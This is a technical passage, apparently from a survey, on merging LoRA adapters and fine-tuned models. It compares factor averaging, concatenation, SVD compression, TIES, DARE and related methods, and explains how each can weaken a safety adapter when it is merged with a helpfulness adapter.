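Jeong and colleagues tried this on whole models, using eight fine-tuned versions each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one trained for safety and the rest for mathematics, coding, translation and following instructions. The fitted function predicted the average score over the five areas well for 150 new mixtures, with typical errors of 1.9 points for Gemma and 1.1 for Llama on a scale of 100. But for Gemma's mathematics scores, its predicted ranking of the mixtures was slightly worse than chance (a rank correlation of −0.24). A good prediction of the average can therefore hide a bad one for the objective a developer cares about most, and anyone who needs a minimum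 level of safety should measure it directly on the chosen mixture.

Requiring the mixing weights to add up to 1 can lower performance. On the Llama benchmarks that Jeong and colleagues used for selection, methods without this restriction produced better mixtures, reaching about 60 points against 56.6. A variant of the two-parameter example shows how. Let $R_1 = -5x^2$ depend only on the first parameter and $R_2 = -5(y-1)^2$ only on the second, and start both runs from $(1, 0)$. The first run changes only $x$ and ends at $(0,0)$, while the second changes only $y$ and ends at $(1,1)$. Their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, scores −1.25 on each reward because it applies only half of each update. Adding both updates at full strength gives $(0, 1)$, which maximizes both rewards. Averaging therefore dilutes each adapter for no benefit when the two objectives need changes to different parameters. But if both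 need the same change to the same parameters, full-strength addition makes that change twice and overshoots.

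## Averaging LoRA factors versus averaging weight updates

A LoRA adapter's file contains the factors $B$ and $A$, not their product, so there are two ways to average two adapters. A developer can multiply out each weight update and average the updates, as the previous section's formulas assumed, or average the two $B$ matrices, average the two $A$ matrices, and multiply the results. Averaging the factors is convenient because the merged adapter has the same rank and file size as the originals, but it usually produces a different model than averaging the updates. Two widely used libraries offer factor averaging, and one uses it by default.

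### How far apart the two averages are

Write the updates as $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$, with the constant $\alpha/r$ absorbed into $B$, and let $\lambda$ be the mixing weight of the second adapter. Averaging the factors gives

$$\big((1-\lambda)B_1+\lambda B_2\big)\big((1-\lambda)A_1+\lambda A_2\big) = (1-\lambda)^2B_1A_1+\lambda^2B_2A_2+\lambda(1-\lambda)(B_1A_2+B_2A_1).$$

The average of the updates is $(1-\lambda)B_1A_1+\lambda B_2A_2$. So averaging the factors shrinks each adapter's own update and adds two cross terms, which multiply one adapter's $B$ by the other's $A$. Since $(1-\lambda)-(1-\lambda)^2$ and $\lambda-\lambda^2$ both equal $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, subtracting the first expression from the second leaves

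$$\lambda(1-\lambda)(B_1A_1+B_2A_2-B_1A_2-B_2A_1)=\lambda(1-\lambda)(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2).$$

The gap between the averaged weight updates and the product of the averaged factors is a covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. For more than two adapters, with mixing weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, the gap is the sum of $\lambda_i\lambda_j(B_i-B_j)(A_i-A_j)$ over all pairs $i<j$.

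The two methods give the same weights at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$ and differ most at $\lambda=1/2$. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, averaging updates moves the weights along a straight line, while averaging factors moves them along a curve. Testing a merging script only at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$, where it returns one of the two specialists, therefore won't show which method it uses.

The gap also vanishes if the adapters share the same $A$ or the same $B$. In federated learning, many clients train on private data and a server averages what they send back. FFA-LoRA, a federated method, makes this averaging exact by freezing $A$ at its random starting values and training only $B$. However, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* that freezing $A$ restricts what each adapter can learn.

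If both adapters continue from the same trained factors $B$ and $A$, so that $B_i = B+\delta B_i$ and $A_i=A+\delta A_i$, the gap becomes

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)(\delta B_1-\delta B_2)(\delta A_1-\delta A_2).$$

Only products of changes remain, so the gap is small when training has changed the adapters little. Suppose no factor changes by more than 10% of its original size. The two differences are then at most 20% each, and the gap is at most $\tfrac14\times0.2\times0.2$, or 1%, of $\lVert B\rVert\,\lVert A\rVert$. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026) make the same expansion for federated learning in *CFLoRA* and note that the error may grow with the number of training steps between averages and with how much the clients' data differ. The error seems likely to be large for separately trained alignment adapters, because developers usually merge them only once, at the end of training, and the data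 for helpfulness and harmlessness can push the weights in opposite directions.

Two adapters trained from scratch with the same random seed start with identical $A$ matrices, so $A_1-A_2$ stays small if $A$ changes little in training. With different seeds, the $A$ matrices are unrelated and the difference can be large. A developer who plans to average factors should at least use the same seed for both runs.

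Guo and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a text-classification model, for three clients on a task about whether one sentence implies another, then compared the clients' factors. The $A$ matrices remained more alike across clients than the $B$ matrices did, and the $B$ matrices grew less alike as the clients' data became more different. Guo and colleagues conclude that $A$ learns general knowledge and $B$ learns client-specific knowledge. But the $A$ matrices may be similar partly because they started from the same random values, if the clients shared an initialization, as they usually do in federated training.

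Their theoretical argument is also weaker for alignment than it looks. They show that in a linear regression with $B$ fixed, the best $A$ doesn't depend on the input distribution. But it does depend on the change to the model that the training data call for, and helpfulness and harmlessness call for different changes. We therefore shouldn't assume that two adapters with opposed objectives would keep similar $A$ matrices.

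### A rank-1 example

Consider two adapters of rank 1 on a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$B_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B_2=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first adapter adds the first input to the first output, and the second does the same with the second input and output. At $\lambda=0.5$, the two ways of averaging give

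$$\text{updates: }\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{factors: }\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the safety adapter's input factor produces a large value when a request looks dangerous, and its output factor pushes the model towards refusing. The helpfulness adapter's input factor produces a large value when the user asks for instructions, and its output factor pushes towards a detailed answer. (Real adapters are much less tidy.) If the updates are averaged, a sign of danger pushes towards refusal at half strength. Averaging the factors instead reduces that push to quarter strength, and a cross term adds an equally strong push towards a detailed answer, a response to danger that neither adapter learned. Gupta, Shanker and Sethi (2026), in *Amortizing Federated Adaptation*, call such cross terms "chimeric" because their two factors were trained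 on different data.

A more basic problem is that averaging factors can cancel two adapters that encode the same update. Flipping the signs of both factors leaves the update unchanged, since $(-B)(-A)=BA$, so averaging the original and flipped updates gives $BA$ again. But averaging their factors gives $\tfrac12(B-B)=0$ and $\tfrac12(A-A)=0$, so the merged adapter does nothing. This matches the formula for the gap, which gives $\tfrac14(2B)(2A)=BA$, the entire update.

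Sign flips are one case of a general ambiguity. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $M$, the factors $BM$ and $M^{-1}A$ have the same product as $B$ and $A$. For example, we could multiply $B$ by 10 and divide $A$ by 10. Averaging these factors with the originals gives $5.5B$ and $0.55A$, whose product is about three times the correct update. The average depends on an arbitrary choice of factors that has no effect on either adapter's behaviour. Training both adapters from the same starting factors makes it unlikely that every sign will flip, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity.

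### Which average the software computes

There are two common-sense rules for applying mixing weights to factors. One multiplies both factors of adapter $i$ by $\lambda_i$, so the adapter's own update gets a weight of $\lambda_i^2$. The other multiplies both by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, which gives the adapter's own update the intended weight $\lambda_i$ but makes the cross terms larger. Neither is right in general:

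| Case | Correct update | $\lambda_i$ on each factor | $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ on each factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rank-1 example, 0.5 each | 0.5 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 0.25 everywhere | 0.5 everywhere |
| Two identical adapters, 0.5 each | $BA$ | $BA$ | $2BA$ |
| An adapter and its sign-flipped copy, 0.5 each | $BA$ | 0 | 0 |
| One adapter alone at 0.5 | $0.5BA$ | $0.25BA$ | $0.5BA$ |

Scaling the factors by the square roots of the weights doubles the update when two identical adapters are weighted 0.5 each, because each summed factor is $2\sqrt{0.5}$ times its original size. In general, $N$ identical adapters, each weighted $1/N$, together produce $N$ times the update. Square roots work better than plain weights when the adapters have little in common, as long as the cross terms do little harm, but plain weights work better when the adapters are nearly the same.

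According to AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the Adapters library merges LoRA adapters by default by applying each mixing weight unchanged to both factors. It also normalises the weights unless the developer turns this off. A safety adapter at 0.3, merged with a helpfulness adapter at 0.7, then contributes its own update at a weight of only 0.3² = 0.09. If the two adapters share an $A$, the cross terms bring that weight back to exactly 0.3, but if their factors are unrelated, the safety adapter is much weaker than the developer intended.

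Negative weights are more dangerous. One way to make a model safer is to train an adapter on harmful answers and subtract it. Under the default rule, however, a weight of −1 negates both factors, so the signs cancel and the merge adds the harmful adapter's own update. AdapterHub documents an option that applies the minus sign only to $B$, which fixes the sign but keeps the cross terms. Another option sums the weight updates and then compresses the result with a singular value decomposition (SVD).

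PEFT has a longer list. The function that merges adapters takes a combination type, and Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation gives `svd` as the default. The main choices are:

| Combination type | What it combines | Ranks of the adapters | Rank of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `linear` | The factors $A$ and $B$ separately | Must be equal | The same |
| `cat` | The updates, by joining the factors side by side | May differ | Sum of the ranks |
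| `svd` | The updates, then compresses the sum | May differ | Chosen by the developer; by default the largest of the ranks |

The rest (`ties`, `dare_linear`, `dare_ties` and `magnitude_prune`) first discard some entries, and the `ties` variants also resolve disagreements in sign. Each works on the factors by default and has a version ending in `_svd` that works on the products. For `ties`, the `_svd` versions seem safer because the sign of an entry in $A$ or $B$ is partly arbitrary.

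Hugging Face's example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is close to an alignment problem because its two adapters come from supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It combines the LoRA factors using `linear` instead of the default, `svd`, possibly because it loads the model in 16-bit precision, which `svd` doesn't support.

The difference is easy to miss because documentation describes PEFT's `linear` option inconsistently. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* states that `linear` works on the individual matrices $A$ and $B$ instead of their product. But Ludwig's *Multi-Adapter PEFT*, the manual of a training tool that calls the same PEFT function, describes it as a weighted sum of the weight deltas, which would be the exact average. PEFT's current reference page gives no formula for `linear`, so it's unclear from that page whether the factors are multiplied by the weights or by their square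 roots. A developer can check by loading one adapter under two names and merging them at 0.5 each. The merged update will equal the original if the installed version uses plain weights, and will be twice as large if it uses square roots.

The mixing weights also don't have to be proportions. For `ties` and the DARE methods, Hugging Face's *Model merging* suggests starting with a weight of 1.0 for every adapter and says values above 1.0 typically work better because they preserve the correct scale. A paper that reports "weights of 0.5 and 0.5" can therefore be describing any of several models, depending on the combination type and library version.

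It remains unclear whether the code for rewarded soups averages factors or updates. The same is true of personalized soups, a later method that merges adapters to suit one user. Rame and colleagues' formula $\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$ is ambiguous because $\theta$ could stand for the full weight matrices or for the trained parameters, which with LoRA are the factors. If the code averages factors, the LLaMA-7B results in the previous section were measured along a curved path through weight space instead of a straight one. The scores would still be valid, but they would be weaker evidence for linear mode connectivity between the adapted models.

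### Exact merging and compression

The simplest exact method is to compute $(1-\lambda)B_1A_1+\lambda B_2A_2$ for each matrix and add it to the frozen weights. This produces a full-size model, so storing one for each user's preferences soon takes a lot of space.

Concatenation keeps the result in the form of an adapter. It places the $B$ matrices side by side and stacks the $A$ matrices on top of each other:

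$$\begin{pmatrix}(1-\lambda)B_1 & \lambda B_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A_1\\A_2\end{pmatrix}=(1-\lambda)B_1A_1+\lambda B_2A_2.$$

Each half of the concatenated $B$ multiplies only the matching half of $A$, so there are no cross terms. The merged adapter has rank $2r$, and the model behaves as if both adapters were active at once. Changing $\lambda$ later only requires rescaling the two halves of $B$. Doubling the rank would halve the usual scale of $\alpha/r$, so the merging code has to keep the original scale.

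Hugging Face reports that `cat` gives great results in most scenarios and recommends trying it first. Its drawback is that the adapters' ranks add up, which makes the merged adapter larger. For one helpfulness adapter and one safety adapter, the added size is negligible. If each has rank 16, the merged adapter has rank 32 and only 1.6% as many parameters as a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix. Merging ten such adapters gives rank 160, or 7.8%, and merging many more can exhaust memory.

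A third exact method, FedEx-LoRA, comes from federated learning. It averages the factors and then adds the missing part to the frozen weights. Ma and colleagues describe this method and object that it changes the base model. For two adapters, the missing part is $\lambda(1-\lambda)(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2)$, which has rank at most $r$, so a developer could instead store it as a second small adapter. The two adapters together would take as much space as concatenation, with no obvious advantage over it.

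To get back to rank $r$, a developer has to discard part of the exact average. An SVD breaks a matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with a size called its singular value. The exact average of two rank-$r$ updates has at most $2r$ pieces, and truncated SVD keeps the $r$ largest. No matrix of rank at most $r$ is closer to the exact average in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). The product of the averaged factors also has rank at most $r$, so it can't be closer to the exact average in this norm than the truncated SVD is.

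For two rank-16 adapters on a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Error | Rank of the merged update | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the updates to the base weights | None | Up to 32 | 16,777,216 |
| Concatenate the factors | None | Up to 32 | 262,144 |
| Truncated SVD of the summed updates | The discarded pieces | 16 | 131,072 |
| Average the factors | $\lambda(1-\lambda)(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2)$ | Up to 16 | 131,072 |

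In the rank-1 example with equal weights, truncated SVD does no better than averaging the factors. The exact average has two singular values of 0.5, so any rank-1 approximation has an error of at least 0.5. Averaging the factors gives the matrix filled with 0.25s, which has exactly that error, so the rank limit alone is enough to explain its size. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, truncated SVD does better, with an error of 0.4 compared with 0.48 for averaging the factors.

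But in this second case, truncated SVD keeps the first adapter at its full weight of 0.6 and deletes the second completely. If the second adapter was for safety, the merged model has no safety training left, even though the SVD has found a closest matrix of rank 1. Truncated SVD keeps whatever is numerically large, and a small update could matter a great deal for refusals. Gupta and colleagues similarly criticize it for ignoring the loss on the task. Update sizes can differ a lot in practice. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that LoRA updates for different tasks vary more in magnitude than full fine-tuning updates do, and proposes a merging method designed around this. A developer who compresses a merged adapter should therefore retest refusals at the same $\lambda$.

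Truncated SVD is also slower. Hugging Face reports that the SVD-based types take about a minute and a half to merge image-generation adapters and need more GPU memory. Much of this extra time and memory is avoidable because the summed update is already the product of two thin matrices. A QR factorisation splits each into an orthogonal part and a small square part, which leaves only a 32 by 32 matrix to decompose for two rank-16 adapters. Ma and colleagues mention a federated method, FedPA-LoRA, that uses this shortcut.

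### Measured effects

Zheng and colleagues give the most direct comparison of merging factors with merging products. They trained LoRA adapters for eight image-classification tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, house numbers and satellite photographs, on three sizes of the CLIP-style vision transformer. They then merged all eight adapters both ways. With plain addition, the average accuracies were:

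| Model | Factors merged separately | Products merged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 62.4% | 74.1% | 11.7 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.3% | 75.9% | 9.6 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.7% | 79.8% | 4.1 points |

Two pruning-based merging methods showed similar differences, from 3.6 to 13.8 points. Zheng and colleagues summarise the results as an average drop of over 10%, which is correct as a relative drop (about 12% over the nine comparisons). The absolute drop averages just under 9 percentage points. ViT-B/32 averages 48.1% without fine-tuning and 88.1% with a separate adapter for each task. Merging products preserves about 65% of this improvement, while merging factors preserves only about 36%.

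These results probably overstate the problem for two adapters. Multiplying the sum of eight $B$ matrices by the sum of eight $A$ matrices gives 8 products of matrices from the same adapter and 56 cross terms, while two adapters give 2 of each. The loss was also much smaller on the largest model, though that model is still far smaller than a modern language model. Nothing in the experiment resembles a conflict between objectives.

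Zheng and colleagues blame cross terms for the loss from merging factors, but merging products also permits a higher rank. Eight rank-16 adapters can have a combined update of rank 128, while merging their factors gives an update of rank at most 16. Compressing the merged products back to rank 16 would distinguish between the two explanations. *LoRA Merging with SVD* offers some evidence of this kind. It reports that merging factors introduces harmful cross terms, that merging products works better, and that an SVD-based merge keeps this advantage while staying low-rank. If so, the rank limit can't be the main cause of the loss.

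The federated-learning papers of 2026 prove more general statements. Gupta and colleagues show that averaging the factors of $K$ adapters with weights $p_i$ gives

$$\sum_i p_i^2B_iA_i+\sum_{i\neq j}p_ip_jB_iA_j,$$

the same split into shrunken updates and cross terms as above. They also prove a lower bound on the error: the size of the combined cross terms minus $\sum_ip_i(1-p_i)\lVert B_iA_i\rVert$. The bound is true but often says nothing. In the rank-1 example it equals about $0.35-0.5=-0.15$, and an error can't be negative anyway, while the actual error is 0.5. The exact formula for the gap is more useful with two adapters.

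Federated training repeats the averaging over many rounds, and Ma and colleagues argue that the error compounds. To avoid this, they pair each of the $r$ columns of $B$ with the matching row of $A$. In each round, every client trains only the column in some pairs and only the row in the others, using the same random split. Each pair then has one vector that is identical across clients, so the cross terms in the gap cancel and averaging the factors is exact. They report better results than other federated methods with RoBERTa and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct.

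This trick wouldn't transfer directly to two new alignment adapters that a developer trains once and then merges. Since $B$ starts at zero, pairs with frozen columns would never learn anything. It could work if both adapters started from the same trained adapter, such as one trained on general instructions.

Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, tested concatenation on a language model. They trained rank-32 adapters for LLaMA-7B on separate skills, froze them, and then learned two mixing weights for each layer from a small sample of both datasets, about 5% of the data. They call this learnable concatenation. In the main test, the model had to solve 1,319 mathematical word problems with awkwardly large numbers by writing a Python program, with one adapter trained on mathematics and one on code:

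| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B without adapters | 5.9% |
| Code adapter | 8.0% |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.2% |
| One rank-64 adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8% |
| Learnable concatenation | 21.1% |

The combination gained 15.2 points over the base model, more than the 10.4 points that the two adapters gained separately. Across three random seeds, it averaged 21.6%, plus or minus about 1.1 points. It also did better than TIES, DARE and LoRA Hub, the methods in the study that merge factors.

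The missing cross terms don't account for all of this advantage. TIES and DARE also delete part of each adapter, and all three methods use the same mixing weights in every layer. Prabhakar and colleagues didn't test a plain average of the factors, but they found that concatenation with both weights fixed at 0.5 was clearly worse than the learned version. Some of the gain therefore comes from learning the weights.

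The comparison with joint training is interesting for helpfulness and safety, but it has similar problems. The jointly trained model sometimes answered in prose when it should have written code, whereas the merged models wrote code more than 99% of the time, so part of their advantage comes from output format. The mixing weights are also learned from data for both skills, so the method is partly joint. Mathematics and coding help each other on this test, while a helpfulness adapter and a safety adapter may push the model toward opposite answers to the same request. And when Prabhakar and colleagues combined three adapters, each trained on a different prompt format, training one model on all the data beat every merging method they tried.

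## Interference between merged updates and ways to reduce it

Exact addition of two weight updates avoids the cross terms described in the previous section, but the merged model can still lose much of what each adapter learned. Interference is the drop in performance on one objective caused by adding an update trained for another. It happens when the updates change the same weight in opposite directions, when they respond to the same inputs and affect the same outputs, or when one update is much larger than the other.

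A small example has all three problems. Suppose a layer has two inputs, one that is large when the user asks for instructions and one that is large when the subject is dangerous. The layer's first output pushes the model towards answering if it is positive and towards refusing if it is negative. The second output controls how detailed the reply is. The helpfulness update $H$ and the safety update $S$ are

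$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}-3&-3\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad H+S=\begin{pmatrix}-2&-3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

$S$ pushes the model towards refusal when the subject is dangerous, but also whenever someone asks for instructions, because nearly all the harmful requests in its training data asked for them. A request for a recipe has the input $(1,0)$. With $H$ alone, the first output is +1 and the model answers. With $H+S$, it is −2 and the model refuses. A request for bomb-making instructions has the input $(1,1)$ and gets −5, a much stronger refusal than necessary.

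$S$ is three times as large as $H$ in Frobenius norm, but mixing weights are enough to fix the problem here. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, the recipe gets +0.2 and the bomb gets −0.4. But a real adapter changes dozens of matrices, and the relative size of the safety and helpfulness updates can differ from one matrix to another. A single mixing weight per adapter may therefore leave safety too strong in one layer and too weak in another.

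Two updates can interfere even when their cosine similarity is zero. Cosine similarity, computed after flattening each update into one long vector, is a common test for interference because updates at right angles are assumed not to disturb each other. Stoica, Ramesh and colleagues give a counterexample in *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024). It uses two tiny networks $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, both trained from zero, whose final weights $(w_1,w_2)$ are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ and so have zero cosine similarity. The first network gives a positive output only for positive $x$ and the second only for negative $x$, but adding their weights gives $w_1=0$, so the merged network outputs zero for every input. In large models, the most important directions of each matrix can also overlap strongly when the overall cosine is small, a finding that *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task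 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to the merging method Iso-CTS.

### Trimming and sign election

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, deal with interference one entry at a time. TIES stands for "trim, elect sign and merge":

1. In each update, keep the $k$% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Call the result $\hat\tau_i$.
2. For each entry, choose the sign with the larger total, $\gamma=\mathrm{sgn}\big(\sum_i\hat\tau_i\big)$.
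3. Average only the non-zero values that have this sign, multiply the average by a constant $\lambda$, and add it to the starting weights.

TIES assumes that small changes are mostly redundant and that the sign with the larger total is the right one. There is good evidence for the first assumption, since keeping only the largest 20% of entries barely affected the performance of eleven specialised models.

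With two adapters, TIES averages the two entries for a parameter if both survive trimming and have the same sign. If their signs differ, it keeps the entry that is larger in magnitude. If only one entry survives trimming, TIES keeps it at full strength. This addresses two problems described in the section on rewarded soups, that averaging dilutes updates that change different parameters and that adding overshoots when both updates make the same change.

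The rule for disagreements is less suitable for safety. In the example, the top left entries are +1 and −3, so TIES resolves the conflict by keeping −3 and deleting the helpfulness adapter's +1, which pushed towards answering. The recipe request then gets −3 instead of the −2 from plain addition, and the model refuses more strongly. The constant $\lambda$ can't restore the deleted entry because it rescales the whole merged result.

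Yadav and colleagues tested TIES on question answering, other language tasks and image classification, not on alignment. They used full fine-tuning and (IA)³, which trains vectors that rescale a model's activations. None of the models used LoRA. These are average scores when a validation set was available for tuning:

| Model | Training | Separate specialists | Joint training | Plain addition | TIES |
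|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, 11 tasks | (IA)³ | 71.4 | 73.1 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| T5-base, 7 tasks | Full | 82.8 | 83.6 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-large, 7 tasks | Full | 88.8 | 88.1 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | Full | 90.5 | 88.9 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| ViT-L/14, 8 tasks | Full | 94.2 | 93.5 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

Plain addition, also called task arithmetic, multiplies the sum of the updates by one tuned constant. TIES did better than plain addition in every row, but joint training beat TIES by 7 to 15 points. The advantage of TIES over plain addition depended on the number of models. With two tasks, TIES and plain addition both lost almost no performance, while simple averaging lost about 10%. A developer merging one helpfulness adapter with one safety adapter might therefore gain little from TIES, although the tasks in these tests didn't require opposite answers to the same input.

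Sign election contributes less than the tuned scale. Removing sign election lowered performance by 1.1 points with (IA)³ and 1.4 with T5-base, whereas removing the tuned scale lowered it by 5.2 and 2.5. *MAGIC* (2025) also reports that the size of a merged update matters. Merged models differ in magnitude from the specialised ones, and correcting this after the merge improved leading methods by 8% on Llama-2.

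However, merging would work much better with correct signs. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a jointly trained (IA)³ model instead of electing them by a vote among the separately trained models, the merged model's score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the 73.1 of joint training. So most of the gap to joint training came from signs that the vote got wrong.

### Random dropping with rescaling

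Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, proposed DARE, which deletes entries at random and enlarges the rest. For a drop rate $p$, each entry $\delta$ of an update becomes

$$\hat\delta=\frac{(1-m)\,\delta}{1-p},\qquad m\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p).$$

Each entry $\delta$ of the update survives with probability $1-p$ and is then multiplied by $1/(1-p)$, so its expected value and the layer's expected output stay the same. The random error in an output $\sum_j\delta_jx_j$ has variance $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j\delta_j^2x_j^2$. If 4,096 inputs contribute equally, the typical error is about 5% of the update's effect on that output when 90% of the entries are dropped, and about 16% when 99% are dropped. Wider layers average over more entries, which may partly explain why a 70-billion-parameter mathematics model worked well at 99% while the 7- and 13-billion versions failed.

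DARE assumes that the changes to the weights are small, and Yu and colleagues found that it works when these changes stay within about 0.002. They also tried it on a coding model whose weights often differed from the chosen starting model's by more than 0.01, because of a long stage of extra pre-training in between. Dropping 10% of those differences reduced the model's score on the HumanEval coding test from 63.41 to 0.

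It's less obvious why random dropping should reduce interference. Dropping leaves the expected sum of the updates unchanged, and each output adds up thousands of entries, so the conflict remains in the output even though only 1% of entries survive in both updates at $p=0.9$. Plain addition after DARE is therefore roughly the same as plain addition with noise.

Applying DARE before TIES makes more difference, but mainly by undoing the effect of TIES. For the same entries, +1 and −3, DARE at $p=0.9$ makes each survivor ten times as large. Only +10 survives with probability 9%, only −30 with probability 9%, and both with probability 1%, in which case TIES keeps −30. The expected result is −2.1, close to the plain sum of −2, whereas TIES alone gives −3.

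Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They merged whole 13-billion-parameter models trained for instruction following, mathematics or code, and did not test safety. When they merged the instruction and mathematics models by plain addition, the merged model solved 66.3% of grade-school math problems with or without DARE. With TIES, it solved 15.8% without DARE and 36.2% with it. For the instruction and code models, TIES gave a HumanEval score of 0 without DARE and 18.3 with it, while plain addition gave 31.7.

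DELLA, introduced in *DELLA-Merging* (Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024), drops small entries at a higher rate than large ones. It drops each entry with its own probability $p_j$ and multiplies the surviving entries by $1/(1-p_j)$. This adds less noise than a uniform rate for the same expected number of deletions. For two entries of size 3 and 1, dropping each with probability 0.5 gives a total variance of $9+1=10$, while dropping the larger with probability 0.25 and the smaller with probability 0.75 gives $3+3=6$. The version in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) adds TIES-style sign election after this sampling, so the larger update still prevails wherever both entries survive and disagree in sign.

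A LoRA update $BA$ has low rank because its rows and columns are closely related. TIES and DARE zero scattered entries of this product, which breaks those relationships and generally produces a high-rank matrix. A developer can then no longer store the update exactly as a small adapter.

### Orthogonal and shared directions

Other methods work with directions instead of entries. Each term in an update's SVD has the form $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, where $v_k$ is an input direction the update acts on, $u_k$ is the direction in which it changes the layer's output, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength. Two updates can interfere when both their input and output directions overlap.

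Task singular vector merging (TSVM) removes the overlap. It keeps the strongest pieces of each update, puts all their output directions side by side in a matrix $U$ and all their input directions in $V$, and replaces each matrix with the closest one whose columns are at right angles. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, write this as

$$\min_{U_\perp}\lVert U_\perp-U\rVert_F\ \text{ subject to }\ U_\perp^\top U_\perp=I,\qquad \Delta W=\sum_i U_\perp^{(i)}S^{(i)}V_\perp^{(i)\top},$$

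with the same minimisation for $V$. Here $S^{(i)}$ contains the original strengths of update $i$.

In the example, the output directions of $H$ and $S$ are 135° apart and their input directions are 45° apart. TSVM rotates each pair until the angle is 90°. The recipe request then gets −1.0 instead of −2, and the bomb request gets −4.8. This halves the unwanted push toward refusal, but the model still refuses the recipe because $S$ remains three times as strong as $H$.

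TSVM treats overlap as harmful, and it fails when two adapters have learned nearly the same thing. Suppose two rank-1 updates have almost identical directions. TSVM applies their shared change once instead of twice, which may be an improvement. But it also needs a second direction at right angles to the first, and the only one available is the tiny difference between the adapters. The merged update includes this difference at full strength, even if it was only noise.

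According to *Model Merging: Foundations and Algorithms* (2026), reducing the overlap between directions raised accuracy in merges of 8, 14 and 20 image classifiers. Discarding weak directions and orthogonalising the rest helped more in combination than separately. Two rank-16 LoRA adapters have only 32 directions in total, which easily fit in a 4,096-dimensional layer, so discarding weak directions matters much less for them.

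KnOTS, the method of Stoica and colleagues, gives the adapters a shared set of output directions without rotating anything. It places the updates side by side and decomposes them together:

$$[\Delta W_1,\dots,\Delta W_n]=U\Sigma\,[V_1^\top,\dots,V_n^\top].$$

Each update is then $U\Sigma V_i^\top$, where the adapters share $U\Sigma$ and each has its own $V_i$. KnOTS merges the $V_i$ with an existing method and multiplies the result by $U\Sigma$. If that method is a weighted sum, KnOTS has no effect, because $\sum_i\lambda_iU\Sigma V_i^\top$ is just the weighted sum of the original updates. KnOTS changes the merged update only when used with a method such as TIES, which treats entries differently according to their size and sign.

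KnOTS doesn't help when one update is much larger than the other. In the example, the safety update also dominates the shared directions, so KnOTS followed by TIES gives the recipe request about −3.0, the same as TIES alone. Zheng and colleagues make the same criticism, that uneven magnitudes remain uneven in the shared space.

Stoica and colleagues merged eight image-classification adapters of rank 16 and measured how much of each adapter's accuracy the merged model kept. Plain addition and TIES both kept 63.7% on average, and KnOTS with TIES kept 68.0%. For six LoRA adapters on Llama-3-8B, each trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 90.2% for plain addition, 90.0% for TIES and 92.9% for KnOTS with TIES. All of these are classification tasks, and none involves a conflict between helpfulness and safety.

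### Why LoRA updates are harder to merge

Stoica and colleagues attribute the poor results of older methods to a lack of alignment between adapters. They fed the same inputs through the updates of different models and compared the outputs using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that is close to 1 when two layers process inputs in similar ways. Updates from full fine-tuning scored very high, and LoRA updates scored much lower. A rank-16 update can use only 16 input directions, so adapters for different tasks may use unrelated ones. But low rank can't be the whole explanation, because KnOTS still improved TIES by about 4 points when the adapters had full rank.

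Zheng and colleagues instead attribute poor merges to the uneven magnitudes of LoRA updates, and found that larger differences were associated with worse merges. When the differences are large, the largest update determines most of the merged result, as in the example.

It's also unclear how large LoRA's disadvantage is. Three studies each used plain addition to merge eight ViT-B/32 image classifiers for the same eight datasets. The fully fine-tuned models of Yadav and colleagues kept about 77% of the individual classifiers' average accuracy after merging. The LoRA models of Stoica and colleagues kept 64%, and those of Zheng and colleagues 84%. How the adapters are trained evidently matters a lot, possibly more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

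### Separating magnitude from direction

DO-Merging, from Zheng and colleagues, addresses the difference in size directly. It splits each update into a magnitude for each of the layer's outputs and a direction of length 1, $\Delta W_i=\alpha_i\overline W_i$, then merges the two parts separately:

$$W=W_0+\lambda\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i\overline W_i\Big).$$

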